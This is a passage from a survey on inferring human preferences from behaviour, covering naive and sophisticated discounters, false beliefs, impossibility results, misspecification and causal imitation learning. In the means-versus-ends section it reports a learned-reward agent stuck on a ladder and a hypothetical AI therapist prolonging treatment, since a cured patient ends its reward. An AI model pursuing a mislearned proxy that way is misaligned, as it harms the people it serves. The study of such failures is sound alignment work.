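The type records whether she discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether she predicts that she will change her mind. A *naive* discounter, like Alice, expects to weigh things tomorrow as she does today, while a *sophisticated* one predicts the change. If Alice were sophisticated, she would know on day 6 that putting the task off meant doing it on day 9, which is worth only 0.27 to her, so she would do it on day 6. By the same reasoning, she would already do it on day 3, six days earlier than the naive Alice with the same preferences.

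Evans and colleagues tested the learner on short walks through a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes just before reaching it. The learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but only slightly more, because she didn't walk past the doughnut shop.

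Another walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids this temptation. If the noodle shop on her route is closed and the learner doesn't know whether she was aware of it, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop shut. The learner's conclusions about her beliefs and her tastes are therefore linked, because the route suggests that she likes noodles if she was sure the shop was open, but provides no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

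These walkers are imaginary, so the researchers compared the learner's conclusions with people's. They told 120 people that the walkers knew the area, and showed them earlier trips to the vegetarian café. This group rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Another 71 people saw no earlier trips, were not told what the walkers knew, and explained a walk in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For each walk, their three most common explanations were also the learner's top three.

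In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once. The learner gave probability 0.59 to her preferring the café, and 54 per cent of the people agreed. The researchers' margin of error is seven percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Even an even split is far from a simple count of her choices, which favours doughnuts two to one. A learner that did not allow for time inconsistency also inferred that she preferred doughnuts. In these experiments, the learner reasoned somewhat as people do about strangers. But people can be wrong about strangers, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

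### People who misunderstand the controls

The café visitor was wrong about one fact, whereas Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, consider people who are wrong about what their actions do. A driver who brakes too late on an icy road may want to stop as much as anyone, but she expects the car to behave as it does on a dry one. Their method assumes that she acts nearly optimally for the world she believes she is in, and uses her actions to estimate what that world is like.

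The learner is first trained on demonstrations of tasks with known rewards. If the demonstrator steers badly towards a known target, the learner can attribute the error to her beliefs about the steering. It then uses those beliefs to interpret her actions when her goal is unknown. Training requires several known tasks, because with only one, any action could be explained by supposing that she thinks it leads straight to the target.

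In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to recover the rewards of a demonstrator with false beliefs about movement. A two-step method, which first estimated those beliefs and then used them in IRL, succeeded. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. This fits the general impossibility result discussed in the next section.

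Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most crashed often, and they played as if they underestimated gravity. From their play, the algorithm estimated a version of the game's physics, slower than the real one, in which the same moves would have made more sense. An assistant then worked out where each player expected a move to take the craft, and chose the thrust that would actually take it there. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

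This is good evidence that the estimated physics was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. A player who understood gravity perfectly but had slow reactions would also look more competent in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also allow that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version. The players' goal was known throughout, so the experiment did not test the part of the method that recovers unknown rewards, which has been shown to work only in simulation.

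### People who are still learning

Reddy and colleagues assume that the player's beliefs stay fixed while the learner watches. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a robot that wrongly assumed a person knew her own tastes often left her worse off than she would have been without one. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies demonstrators who are still learning how their environment works.

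In their smallest example, action A usually produces an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. Someone who knows this picks the action that usually gives her favourite. At ε = 0.5, the two actions are equally good, and her choice reveals nothing. A newcomer starts by picking at random. If she picks A and gets a banana, she leans towards A next time if she prefers bananas and towards B if she prefers apples. A learner that saw the banana can therefore infer her taste from her next choice, however unreliable the actions are. When ε is small, the learner can infer more from the choices of someone who already understands the environment.

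The learner benefits only if it models her as learning. In a larger grid world with 25 possible reward functions, the right one started with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 demonstrations by someone who was still learning, a learner that modelled her behaviour as fixed had barely raised that probability. A learner that modelled her as changing, but got the details of how she learned wrong, usually did much better. When her learning rule was in the middle of the range that Giles and Chan tested, this learner reached at least 20 per cent under most of the wrong settings. The early demonstrations misled the fixed-behaviour learner most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording starts.

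Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove limits on what such observation can achieve in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They first assume only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, which means that the average reward she loses by not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. Someone who watches only thrillers may love them and dislike everything else, or she may like every genre equally, and her choices are the same in both cases. No algorithm can be sure of recovering more than her top choice, which is little help when no thrillers are available.

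Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for a person whose choices are noisily rational and whose estimates approach the truth. She still sometimes chooses genres she likes less, and how often she chooses each one reveals how much she likes it. If the learner knows how noisy her choices are, it can estimate her whole scale of preferences with an average error that shrinks over time. They point out that this is still not a realistic model of people with limited reasoning ability.

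### When a bias reveals more than good sense

The learner can also infer more from Alice's delay than it could have from prompt work. If she were rational and did the task on the first day, the learner could conclude only that R is greater than 1. But suppose the learner knows that she is a naive hyperbolic discounter. She puts the task off until the last day only if R is less than 1 + 2k, and does it then only if R is greater than 1 + k. If k = 1 and she does the task on the last day, R must be between 2 and 3.

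Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, and gave the learner the correct model of each. In randomly generated environments, seven of the eight could be more informative than perfect rationality at the right strength. The exception combined loss aversion with sensitivity that declines as gains and losses grow.

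One of their driving simulations shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little. A driver who plans three steps ahead also merges if she cares little, but if she cares a lot she tries to overtake by going off the road. The short-sighted driver drives worse, but her behaviour depends more on her preferences, so the learner can infer more from it. With four possible sets of preferences, the learner's probability for the right one stayed near 25 per cent after watching the far-sighted driver and rose to a geometric average of about 50 per cent after watching the short-sighted one.

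Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. If the forecast is always certain, everyone who dislikes rain takes an umbrella on the same days, but if it gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, the choice shows how much someone minds getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella for nothing. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make these preferences easier to identify, and that the learner can sometimes identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

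All this depends on the learner's model of the mistake. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored them and kept its prior. In one example, a person goes to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one farther away. The learner infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her.

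The learner's model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many of the simulations, a learner that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness was better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model to get *more* from a biased person than from a rational one. If k is unknown, for example, Alice's behaviour fits R = 2.6 with k = 1 and R = 20 with k = 10 equally well. To tell these apart, the learner would need to see her choose between things whose value it already knew, such as $100 today and $300 tomorrow, where she would wait if k = 1 but not if k = 10. Reddy and colleagues used the same remedy for false beliefs.

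### Recent tests with people

Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. Some recent work still uses simulations. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, recovers a simulated user's cognitive limits almost exactly from passive observation.

Studies of real people usually test whether a better model of their mistakes predicts their behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies with the same reward function but different planning horizons, and let the mixture of policies vary with the situation. On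 episodes not used in training, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 55 to 65 per cent for the road crossing and from 63 to 72 per cent for the highway. Measures based on the inferred foresight also correlated with how anxious or impulsive people said they were.

So people's foresight does seem to be limited and to vary from moment to moment. It is less clear whether modelling it gives a truer picture of what they want. Kim and colleagues inferred a reward function consistent with the one that standard IRL had found, so most of the improvement may have come from a better account of how people plan. Steinhardt and Evans explain why prediction is a weak test of values. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth, a model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model with the right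 goal could easily score lower because of a few small errors elsewhere.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) tests more directly how people's beliefs about an AI system affect their preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and developers train the system to produce more of what those people prefer. A person judging two half-finished manoeuvres by a self-driving car might prefer the bolder one if she thinks the car is skilful enough to complete it. The researchers primed participants with different ideas of what a system could do, which changed both their beliefs about it and the preferences they reported. In theory and in simulation, a mismatch between these beliefs and the system's real abilities led to worse policies. The researchers have not yet tested this effect in a full training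 run based on human judgements.

### Which wants to serve

A learner that correctly identifies a mistake still has to decide what to do about it. It can simply tell the café visitor that the café is closed. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises a harder case. Someone smokes because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and he would stop if he knew the risks. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help him get cigarettes or serve the preferences he would have with accurate beliefs, and leaves the question open. The AI could first tell him the facts, but he may not believe them.

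Alice's case raises a similar question, even though she has no false beliefs about the task. A learner that reports R = 2.6 has treated her impatience as a bias and her undiscounted valuation as what she really wants. That seems right for Evans and colleagues' example of a smoker who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. It is less obviously right for someone who relaxes for eight days, hands in the paper on time and regrets nothing. This person's nine choices could be identical to Alice's, so the learner would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what each says about her choices afterwards.

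## One behaviour, several possible sets of values: a proof that demonstrations are not enough

Alice and a contented procrastinator could make the same nine choices while wanting different things. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that if a learner assumes nothing about how rational a person is, any behaviour is compatible with any set of values. This holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

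The proof describes a person in two parts. The reward function R is what she wants. The *planner* p is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her reasoning, habits and biases. Formally, the planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while Alice's planner returns a policy of putting off tedious work. The learner sees only the policy and has to work out both p and R.

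### One cup of tea, three explanations

Suppose a café offers a woman tea or coffee, and she takes the tea.

| Explanation | Tea is worth | Coffee is worth | Her planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and prefers tea | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth most |
| She is perfectly anti-rational and prefers coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth least |
| She has no preferences | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever it is worth |

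All three predict that she chooses tea, but they imply different actions for an assistant. The assistant should bring her tea if she is rational and coffee if she is anti-rational. If she has no preferences, it can bring either.

Watching her for a year wouldn't show which values she has, because the same construction works for any policy, however complicated. The learner can make her look rational by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. It can make her look anti-rational by reversing the sign of every reward and assuming her planner seeks the lowest one. It can also assume that her planner ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule. That planner returns the same policy whatever R is, so no reward function can be ruled out.

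IRL has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best, and observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve some of the other ambiguities. When the person's rationality is unknown, the resulting ambiguity can change which behaviour is best, and observing more environments doesn't resolve it.

The learner can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. If one drink is worth 1 and the other −1, serving the wrong one loses two points compared with serving the right one. A learner that doesn't know which is which can toss a coin and lose one point on average, which is half the maximum.

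### Why the simplest explanation is not the intended one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's complete policy is a billion bits long. A planner and reward function that reproduce the policy can't together be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function is itself a way to compute the policy. The three explanations of the tea come very close to this minimum, since each is the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "ignore the rewards and do this".

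The explanation that people would recognise as correct must also specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy doesn't already contain this information. For example, Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine the explanation. This part of their argument is a conjecture, not a proof.

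The intended explanation of a person's behaviour provably has a mirror image of similar complexity, in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants and always fails to get it. A learner that accepted this explanation would try to bring about what she most wants to avoid.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Somebody could design a language that expresses the intended explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Explanations of similar complexity can also differ greatly in probability, because each extra bit halves an explanation's probability under the usual simplicity prior. If reversing the signs takes ten extra bits, the mirror image is about a thousand times less likely than the intended explanation. A preference for simplicity might therefore rule out the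 mirror image, but it would still favour the fixed rule if the intended explanation is much longer.

Penalising programs that take a long time to run does not help either. Nor does requiring only the planner or only the rewards to be simple, because the fixed rule has the simplest possible reward function and the other two explanations have very simple planners. But the proof allows the planner to be any function, and we can make narrower assumptions about people. Learning values from behaviour may therefore still be possible, but it requires an assumption about how people plan.

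### The easy version of the problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion with a less formal argument. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner had to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and argued that it was still far from solved.

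Christiano argues that a learner that only has to match an expert can use the table to copy her. To do better than the expert, it must decide which of her actions to improve on, and that requires a model of her mistakes. He therefore calls this model "the main affair" rather than a small correction added at the end.

Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model, because it rewards accurate prediction, and a perfectly accurate model of the person reproduces her mistakes. It also isn't obvious what she would do if she made no mistakes. Christiano suspects that any principled answer to what the human brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which no one hopes an AI system will pursue.

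He thinks a simple model of mistakes is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

People often judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. For example, nobody in the café wonders whether the woman hates tea and is perfectly anti-rational. Developers could try to give a learner the same assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set would let it infer the rest from data.

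Asking her what she prefers would not by itself reveal her values, because speaking is also behaviour, and Christiano's table would include her answer to every question. An anti-rational coffee lover would say that she prefers tea. Her answer becomes useful once the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable in a café but is still an assumption about her planner. The learner would also have to decide which answer to believe, because people's answers can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change how people describe their values, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

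An observer might also look at how the demonstrator reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a very strong hand matches the bet of an opponent who is betting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she were a computer program, anyone who could read the code would see which estimate she had used, but an observer studying a human brain would first have to work out what its activity means.

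### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues estimated people's false beliefs from tasks whose goals were already known. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) also started from tasks with known goals, but did not specify in advance what kind of mistake the demonstrator would make. They trained a neural network to predict a simulated demonstrator's moves in 7,000 small mazes from each maze's map and rewards, which made the network a model of how the demonstrator plans. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the demonstrator's moves in another 1,000 mazes. This works only if the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks.

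Another version of the method had no known rewards and assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The researchers tested all the methods on 12 demonstrators: an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner, an underconfident planner, and a noisy version of each. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

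| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed she was optimal | 67% |
| Assumed she was noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned her planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started with an optimal planner and adjusted it | 86% |
| Learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. With an optimal demonstrator, the learner that started from scratch learned almost nothing about her goals, yet it predicted 72 per cent of her moves correctly when the walls changed, compared with 64 per cent for the learner that started with an optimal planner.

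Learning the planner also lowered performance, because the network planned only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning calculation scored 98 per cent and the network trained on known rewards scored 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their detailed results are more mixed. The exact calculation beat the learned planners for every biased demonstrator without noise, but it scored below 10 per cent for two of the noisy ones, where the learned planners scored about 80 to 90. The experiment involved no real people.

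Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, don't model the planner. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards behind it, so that it learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. Given a few recordings of a person and a new state, it predicts how much that state is worth to her. The recordings don't have to show her attempting the task, so she could point at what she wants instead. The method came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

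Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no other method can do better on average. The proof assumes that people behave the same way during training and when the method is used. This result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone does not. A researcher can set those rewards in a maze or a robotics task, but not for a person's life as a whole. People may also pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own.

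### What a slightly wrong model costs

Any practical model of a person will be wrong somewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors are harmless. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can still find the best policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact frequencies.

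The learner may still get the rest of her preferences wrong. Suppose she likes coffee more than juice, but chooses tea 50 per cent of the time, juice 30 per cent and coffee 20 per cent. The learner correctly infers that she likes tea best, but when the tea runs out it brings her juice. It is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if any error in its model is confined to her reliability, β. A learner that assumes she is perfectly optimal cannot tolerate any error in its model.

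*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected, a nearly correct discount rate (the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay) doesn't guarantee nearly correct conclusions. In an invented example, a person gains 990 points for entering a certain room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If her discount rate is 0.99, the visit is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0 points, so these rewards don't affect her behaviour. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.99 therefore can't tell whether they are part of her reward function. But if her real rate is 0.98, the visit would be worth 990 − 980 = 10 points. If the rewards were a million times larger, they would outweigh everything else she cares about, and the learner still couldn't rule them out.

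Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that even an assumed discount rate arbitrarily close to the real one doesn't guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large. They prove the same for small mistakes about what the person's actions lead to.

Tiny errors in her observed behaviour can be even worse. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea by 0.01 points chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by the same amount chooses tea 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in how often she is observed choosing tea therefore reverses the learner's conclusion about which drink she prefers.

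These are worst cases. The person in the last example hardly cares what she drinks, so the mistake does her little harm, and a learner that favours simple reward functions would probably not infer a huge reward for entering a room. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single strange counterexample is enough to invalidate their guarantees, and that ruling out such reward functions in advance might restore some of them. But the designer would have to avoid ruling out the true reward function as well.

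Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also begin with a worst case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they are more optimistic. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person who differs very slightly from the learner's model of her can still lead the learner to infer badly wrong values. For this to happen, she would have to be biased towards exactly the angles that happen to appear in the recordings, which is unlikely in practice.

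They then prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred rewards is limited:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(π*, π̃)

Here θ* are the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ are the learner's estimates of them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's action probabilities π̃ are from the person's real ones π*. The constant c measures how sharply the fit to the person's behaviour worsens as the rewards move away from the best-fitting ones. Halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the error in the rewards.

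The main condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person turn away from it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate won't make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but many natural biases satisfied it. In simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, including tests with human data, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the rewards.

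Hong and colleagues' theorem also assumes that exactly one reward function fits the behaviour best, which is false in the example of the room. Skalse and Abate object to this assumption and to the way the theorem measures error. If coffee has a reward of 0, changing the reward for tea from 0.01 to −0.01 makes coffee the better choice, even though the two tea rewards are almost the same. The two sets of results are compatible. Better models of people do help under Hong and colleagues' conditions, but a designer would first need a way to rule out the other reward functions that fit the behaviour.

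### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund et al., 2025) studies an error in reward functions learned from human judgements about which states are better, rather than from demonstrations. A person judging a state may consider how useful it is for reaching something else. If the learner even slightly confuses this usefulness with her wanting the state for its own sake, the result can be the worst possible policy.

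The example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where it loses one point per step. It can stay there or move to the goal, where it earns M points and is sent back to the waiting state.

Take ε = 1/15 and M = 20. The best policy is to always try to move. An agent that does this spends 15 steps out of 17 waiting, one in the intermediate state, and one at the goal, so it earns (20 − 1)/17 ≈ 1.12 points per step. The worst policy is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns −1 point per step.

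The intermediate state is unpleasant, but its *value*, which counts expected future rewards, is high because the goal is one step away. Suppose the learner's reward function is a mixture of 85 per cent true reward and 15 per cent value (measured relative to the waiting state).

| State | True reward | Value | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
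| Goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

The learner calculates that an agent earns (1.66 + 19.83)/17 = 1.26 points per step if it keeps moving and 1.66 if it stays in the intermediate state. So the learner stays there, and the person gets the worst result the environment allows. With these numbers, this happens once value makes up more than about 12.6 per cent of the mixture. If the goal is worth 1,000 points and ε is one in a thousand, 0.2 per cent is enough.

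Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can produce this confusion. When people compare two short clips, the learner usually assumes that they prefer the one with more reward, but they may also consider how promising the situation is at the end of each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do consider this, and each clip shows a single step, the learner recovers the value of each state instead of its reward. Longer clips give a mixture of the two.

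Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then gradually extend the time. A system that had learned to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake could repeat it indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would leave and the reward would end.

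The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever an agent can rarely reach the most rewarding states but can easily remain in unrewarding states that lead to them.

IRL from demonstrations can in principle avoid this confusion, because its model of choice includes future rewards. But the model also has to include what the person thinks her actions will lead to. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. A learner that doesn't represent her belief that vaccination helps prevent flu may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no reason to protect her from flu in other ways.

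## The tail light the drone did not record: when exact copying fails

A learner that copies a demonstrator exactly may do no better than chance, even if the demonstrator knows what she wants, believes only true things and never makes a mistake. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with the example of a drone filming a highway. A learner uses the footage, which shows each car's position and speed, to work out when a driver should accelerate. But the drone doesn't record the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches.

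Each variable in their model is 0 or 1. Z is what the drone records about the traffic, L is the tail light (1 if it is on), and X is the driver's action (1 if she accelerates). Y is her score, which the learner never sees. Z is a coin toss, and so is U, which stands for everything else that affects the light. The expression a ⊕ b (exclusive or) is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1.

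L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

These rules produce four situations, all equally likely:

| Traffic (Z) | Tail light (L) | Driver's action (X) | Driver's score (Y) | Score for X = 0 | Score for X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The driver always scores 1. The learner sees only the traffic and her action, and in its data she accelerates half the time for either value of Z. An exact copy of P(x | z) therefore chooses each action with probability 0.5 and scores 0.5 on average. Every other policy that depends only on Z also averages 0.5, because for each value of Z, each action is right in one row and wrong in the other.

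More footage doesn't help, because even with a perfect estimate of P(x | z), the learner would still be tossing a coin. The footage also contains no sign that something is missing, since a driver who really did toss a coin would produce the same recordings.

The model shows how badly exact copying can fail, but the result is usually less severe in real traffic. When Z = 1, the driver in the model accelerates because the light is on, which no sensible driver would do. The positions and speeds of real cars also reveal a good deal about when to brake.

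### Blocking the back door

Zhang and colleagues call the demonstrator's performance *imitable* if the learner can compute, from the recordings alone, a policy π for which

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the known causal structure. The right-hand side is how often each outcome occurs when the demonstrator acts, and the left-hand side is how often it occurs when the learner acts instead. The equation has to hold in every such model because the learner doesn't know which one is true, and it can't check its results because it never sees Y.

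A *causal diagram* represents the known structure with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and no numbers. In the highway diagram, an action (X) and its outcome (Y) are linked in more than one way. Accelerating affects the outcome, and this link remains when the learner takes over, because its acceleration has the same effect as the driver's. The tail light (L) also links them, because it influences the driver's action and is relevant to the outcome (X ← L → Y). This link is called a *backdoor path* because it enters X through an arrow pointing into X. It breaks when the learner takes over, because the learner's action doesn't respond to the light.

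The learner can match the demonstrator if what it sees blocks every non-causal link between action and outcome. To apply this test, delete the arrows that leave X, so that only the non-causal links remain. Then look for a set of variables **Z**, all visible to the learner, that makes X and Y independent:

(Y ⊥ X | **Z**) in the diagram without the arrows out of X

If such a set exists, the learner can match the demonstrator by copying P(x | **z**). Zhang and colleagues also prove that if no such set exists, no policy computed from the recordings is guaranteed to match her in every model with that diagram.

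The highway case fails the test because the link through the light remains open even when the learner knows the traffic. Now suppose the light doesn't affect the outcome, which removes the arrow from L to Y. The driver still reacts to the light, but the case passes because both remaining backdoor paths (X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y) run through the traffic, which the learner can see. A copy will accelerate at different moments from the driver, but equally often in each kind of traffic, and the difference in timing no longer matters.

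An imitator can match the demonstrator and still do poorly. If the score in this second case is Y = X ⊕ Z, the driver averages only 0.5 because she reacts to an irrelevant light, and her imitator averages the same. Someone who knew the scoring rule would accelerate only when Z = 0 and always score 1.

The recordings can't show which diagram is right, because the drone would collect exactly the same data on Z and X whether or not the tail light affected the outcome. The designer has to know that from another source, and a designer who knows that the tail light matters would often do better to record it. The test is most useful when the footage already exists or the missing variable can't be recorded.

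It can also show that a learner should ignore something it sees. In an experiment based on real highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues added a car in the left lane. Its braking depends on the front car's tail light and on the weather, and the weather also affects the score. Given the traffic, the driver's own action does not depend on the weather. But a learner that uses the left-hand car will act differently in different weather, which changes its results. The learner that used only the front car's speed reproduced the driver's distribution of scores almost perfectly, with an L1 distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions, compared with 0.2937 for the learner that used everything it could see.

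### Matching the driver without copying her

The backdoor test uses only the diagram. When it fails, the learner may still be able to find a matching policy from the recorded frequencies, provided it can see some intermediate result. Suppose the pedal (X) changes the car's speed (W), the speed changes the gap to the car in front (S), and the outcome depends only on the gap. The front car's braking, which the learner can't see, affects both the driver's use of the pedal and the gap. If the learner finds a policy that produces each size of gap as often as the driver did, the outcomes must match too. Zhang and colleagues call S a *surrogate* for the outcome.

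The learner first has to work out what each action would do to the gap if it were chosen without regard to the hidden braking. It can do this in two stages. The hidden braking doesn't affect how the pedal changes the speed, so the learner can read that straight from the data. It then estimates how the speed changes the gap, averaging over the driver's actions in their usual proportions so that the hidden link cancels out:

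P(s | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(s | w, x′) P(x′)

This is the *front-door formula*. In one of Zhang and colleagues' numerical examples, where the learner can see the final result, the demonstrator chooses X = 0 on 82 per cent of occasions and gets a result of 1 equally often. According to the formula, always choosing X = 0 would give a 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and always choosing X = 1 would give it with probability 0.18. A learner that always chooses X = 0 therefore gets a 1 as often as she does. One that copies her proportions gets it only 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 70 per cent of the time.

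They also tested the method with pictures of handwritten digits as W, which is harder because the learner has to estimate probabilities for whole images. Its error was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for plain copying. The method does not work in the original highway case, where the drone records nothing between the action and the outcome.

### The horn the car cannot hear

Self-driving cars generally use cameras or lidar and ignore sound, but human drivers react to horns and screeching tyres. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who responds to a horn. Three coin tosses, F, B and S, represent the traffic in front, behind and to the side. The horn is H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, and the driver matches her action to it (X = H), so her score, ¬X ⊕ F ⊕ B ⊕ S, is always 1.

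A learner with cameras on every side can't hear the horn, but it can see everything that determines whether the horn sounds, so it computes F ⊕ B ⊕ S and also scores 1. Without the side cameras, it scores 0.5 whatever it does. A learner can therefore do without the demonstrator's senses if it can get the same information another way.

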